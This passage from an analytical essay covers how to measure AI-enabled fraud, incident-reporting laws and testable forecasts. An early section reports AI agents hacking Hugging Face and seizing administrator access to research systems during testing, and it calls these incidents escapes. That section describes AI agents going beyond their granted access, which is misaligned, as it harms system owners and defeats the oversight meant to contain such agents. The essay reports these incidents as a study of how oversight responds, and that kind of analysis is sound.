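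(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 50%.

On these numbers, the two pieces of evidence cancel out. A binding rule within a year would be much more informative, because it is harder to get and so less likely if oversight will be slow.

The other incidents of 2026 add less evidence than one might expect from their number. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, but they did so in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, when the press and politicians were already paying attention. By September, nobody could separate the response to the Hugging Face incident from the response to later events.

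All of the responses so far also came while public interest was intense. The FBI's work on mortgage fraud faded within a few years of a crisis in which millions of people lost their homes. One of the break-in's investigators calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" (Planned Obsolescence). If that is right, it matters a great deal whether OpenAI's new rules are still in force after public interest declines.

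Finally, this incident had an outside victim that could report it. Hugging Face detected the intruders and announced the breach before OpenAI had connected the breach to its own tests. In the same month, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's research systems, where no outsider would have noticed. As KQED points out, no law in force required companies to tell the public about such escapes, so outsiders don't know how many others there have been or how the companies responded.

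## What should be measured instead of total losses?

Reported fraud losses are the product of four quantities:

reported losses = attempts × success rate × average loss × share of losses reported.

In an invented example, scammers approach 10 million people in a year, 0.1% of them pay, each victim loses $5,000, and victims report 20% of the money. Reported losses are then $10 million. If they rise to $12.5 million the next year, any one of these changes could explain it:

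| What changed | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 million | 12.5 million |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 0.125% |
| Average loss | $5,000 | $6,250 |
| Share of losses reported | 20% | 25% |

Only a higher success rate would suggest that scams had become more convincing. The average loss could rise because share prices went up and victims had more savings to lose. If AI doubles the number of attempts while better defences halve the success rate, the changes cancel out and total losses stay the same.

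Researchers can separate some of these causes when they know how often people were exposed to a harm. Recorded crashes of self-driving cars in the US nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 537 to 1,021. But *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cars drove about 3.3 times as far, so crashes per mile fell by about 42%. The paper classes the trend in deepfake investment scams as "unclassifiable", because nobody records the scams that people see and ignore. Its best guess is that attempts grew faster than harm, which would mean that each attempt became less likely to work.

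### Five better measures

The measures below track criminals' adaptation, platforms' incentives and the speed of enforcement more directly than total losses do. The 30-day and seven-day limits are suggestions.

| Measure | Definition | Who holds the data | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of a defence | Days until a new defence has lost half its initial effect on the share of scam attempts that get through | Platforms, banks, AI developers | Not routinely |
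| Return rate | Share of removed scammers who are back within 30 days | Platforms, AI developers | Not routinely |
| Reports acted on | Share of valid user reports that lead to action within seven days | Platforms | Mostly only totals of removals |
| Enforcement lag | Time from the first public evidence of a harm to a binding action against those responsible | Courts, regulators, news archives | Yes, but scattered |
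| Cost per successful scam | What criminals spend, divided by the number of victims who pay | Criminals, and in part advertising platforms, police and blockchain-tracing firms | Only fragments |

To calculate a return rate, a company has to recognise scammers who come back under another name, for example by their payment card or device. One company's figure also leaves out scammers who move to a competitor, unless the companies compare records.

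Measuring the share of reports that Meta acted on would have exposed its problem early. A 2023 estimate by Meta's staff implies that the company acted on only 4% of reports about scammers' messages, and outsiders know this only because someone leaked internal documents.

Measures of enforcement lag should include unfinished cases, because leaving them out would make the slowest regulators look fast. Suppose four of ten harms led to binding action after 6, 10, 14 and 20 months, and the other six cases are still open after 30 months. The finished cases took 12.5 months on average, but the median for all ten is more than 30 months.

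Cost per successful scam comes closest to measuring what AI adds. If a gang spends $50,000 on adverts, staff, software and laundering and 25 people pay, each success costs $2,000. If AI lets the gang defraud 50 people for the same money, the cost falls to $1,000. A good defence raises the cost, even if the gang keeps its income steady by making more attempts. Wages and advertising prices also affect the figure, so an analyst would need separate data on them.

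### From raw records to a half-life

Suppose a platform introduces an identity check for advertisers. Its records show when each advert arrived, whether the platform blocked it or showed it to users, and whether staff later confirmed it was a scam. All figures in this example are invented.

| Period | Scam adverts submitted | Shown to users | Share shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week before the check | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
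| Week 1 | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Week 2 | 1,200 | 156 | 13% |
| Week 3 | 1,500 | 270 | 18% |
| Week 4 | 2,000 | 520 | 26% |

The check first cuts the share shown from 40% to 10%. It has lost half of that effect when the share climbs back to 25%. A straight line between the middle of week 3 and the middle of week 4 reaches 25% on about day 24, so the half-life is about 24 days.

By week 4, users see 520 scam adverts, more than they did before the check. At the old rate they would have seen 800, so the higher total does not mean that the check failed.

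The figure of 520 is an estimate. At the end of week 4, staff have confirmed only 312 of that week's adverts as scams, because many victims haven't complained yet. In earlier months, staff had confirmed about 60% of scam adverts by this stage, so the platform divides 312 by 0.6. Without this correction, the share would appear to be about 17%, and the defence would seem to be still working.

### Borrowing from disease surveillance

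Epidemiologists call this kind of correction nowcasting and use it because reports of new infections also arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI incidents, and also adjusts for how widely people use a technology and how much the media cover it. The paper then places each type of harm in one of six phases, which run from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control.

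The method of deriving phases from news-based incident records was checked on self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision. The phases derived from news matched those from the mandatory reports in only 15% of months, compared with about 10% by chance. A person with some knowledge of the industry who read the same news records was better at spotting the important changes.

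For deepfakes, there are no mandatory reports to check estimates against. Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of "stars" that programmers gave eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They found that risk rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for 43 months. The result held when they varied the settings, but it may still be inaccurate because stars measure how many programmers liked a tool, not how many criminals used it.

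The same analysis found that deepfake risk fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but not after broad government initiatives in later years. This fits the evidence from banks that rules work best where a company can block the scam directly. But the finding that risk fell is based on very few deepfake incidents, because the database held only a handful for 2020.

### Reporting laws leave most fraud out

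Mandatory reports would be much better raw material than news stories, but the new AI laws cover very little fraud.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, doesn't expressly postpone the reporting duty, but that duty probably has little practical effect until the other rules apply. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents, and the amendment didn't delay their duties, according to National Law Review.

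A victim's lost savings might count as "serious harm to property", one of the Act's categories. But a developer whose model translated the scammer's messages would rarely learn that anyone had lost money. Banks won't supply the missing reports either. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents*, incidents in financial services trigger extra reports under the Act only if they involve fundamental rights, such as a discriminatory loan decision.

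Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Gomez and colleagues point out that purely financial harm counts only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion in losses. AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled $893 million, so they would have fallen below the threshold even if one scam had caused them all.

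Outsiders will also learn little from the Californian reports, because they are exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The state must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027 (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*).

New York and Illinois have followed California in passing laws. New York's takes effect in 2027 and uses California's definition of an incident (American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California may go further, since the governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in November 2026 (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

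The OECD's common reporting framework has a wider scope. Its definition of an incident covers harm to property from the use of AI, so a scam could qualify. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, including how AI contributed and who was harmed. But the framework doesn't require anyone to report. The OECD has described plans to accept submissions based on it, while its existing monitor relies on news reports (OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*).

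Payment regulators are a more promising source of data on fraud. The UK regulator already has figures for each bank, and it could ask banks to record where a scam began and whether anyone had found evidence of AI. Identifying the AI tool would still be hard. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of the incidents added to the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown developer.

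Regulators would also need a rule for when to act on a harm that never stops. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying financial firms, which compare fraud losses with a baseline and investigate abnormal changes. For example, if 20% of banned scammers normally return within a month, a rise to 30% could trigger an inquiry. But a return rate that stayed at 60% would never trigger one, so regulators would need a fixed limit as well.

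### A prediction that could fail

After a disaster, anyone can find a fraud statistic that seems to have foreshadowed it. A fair test needs a prediction, a deadline and a definition of failure, all published before the outcome. Aviation and epidemiology use incident data for forecasting, but Sidhu and colleagues list forecasting new kinds of AI failure this way as an open problem.

Here is one way to test the institutional claim, again with invented numbers. In January 2027, an independent group ranks 20 companies that offer AI models by the share of valid fraud reports they acted on in 2026. During 2027, outside testers look for serious security flaws in the companies' AI agents and report them. The group predicts that companies in the top half of the ranking will fix 80% of these flaws within 90 days, and that companies in the bottom half will fix 40%. A rival forecast, made without the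 fraud data, is 60% for all companies.

On 31 March 2028, the group scores both forecasts. For each flaw, it takes the difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 if the company fixed the flaw in time and 0 if not, and squares it. The average is called a Brier score, and lower is better. If both halves have the same number of flaws, the scores would be:

| What happens | Forecast using fraud data | Forecast ignoring fraud |
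|---|---|---|
| Top half fixes 80%, bottom half 40% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Both halves fix 60% | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The group could agree in advance to count the prediction as failed unless the fraud forecast scores at least 0.02 better than the comparison forecast. A harder test would use a comparison forecast based on each company's past record of fixing security flaws. If that forecast is just as accurate, the fraud data isn't needed.

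One successful test wouldn't be conclusive, because 20 companies is a small sample and flaws at the same company aren't independent. The group would have to repeat the test and publish its failures as well as its successes.

Testing the capability claim requires a different prediction, for example that a sustained fall in the cost per successful scam will come at least three months before a rise in break-ins run mostly by AI. That prediction would probably have failed in 2025, when hackers seem to have automated their work before scammers did.

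### What could go wrong

Companies and regulators can improve their numbers without reducing fraud. A platform could act on a larger share of valid reports by making reports harder to file, or by calling fewer of them valid. It could lower its measured rate of returning scammers by looking for them less. Regulators could shorten their enforcement lag by settling easy cases and not pursuing big ones.

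Outside checks would make this harder. An auditor could judge a random sample of rejected reports, or submit harmless imitations of scam adverts every week and count how many got through. These test adverts would also solve the problem of unknown attempts, because the auditor would know how many it had sent. Platforms might learn to recognise them, though, as some spam sellers tried to do with investigators' test purchases.

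Publishing a list of defences with short half-lives would also show scammers which ones to attack, so regulators might have to withhold the details for several months. Matching banned scammers across companies would mean sharing personal data, including data about people banned by mistake.

Good fraud data could also draw attention away from risks that produce no comparable data. A government might have weekly figures on scam adverts and almost none on attempts to misuse biology, then spend its money where it can show progress. BP made a similar mistake at Texas City when it relied on injury rates. Publicity could make the imbalance worse. Abraham and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database said in a blog post that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model", and that four days later the Guardian reported the post's findings as those of a "study".
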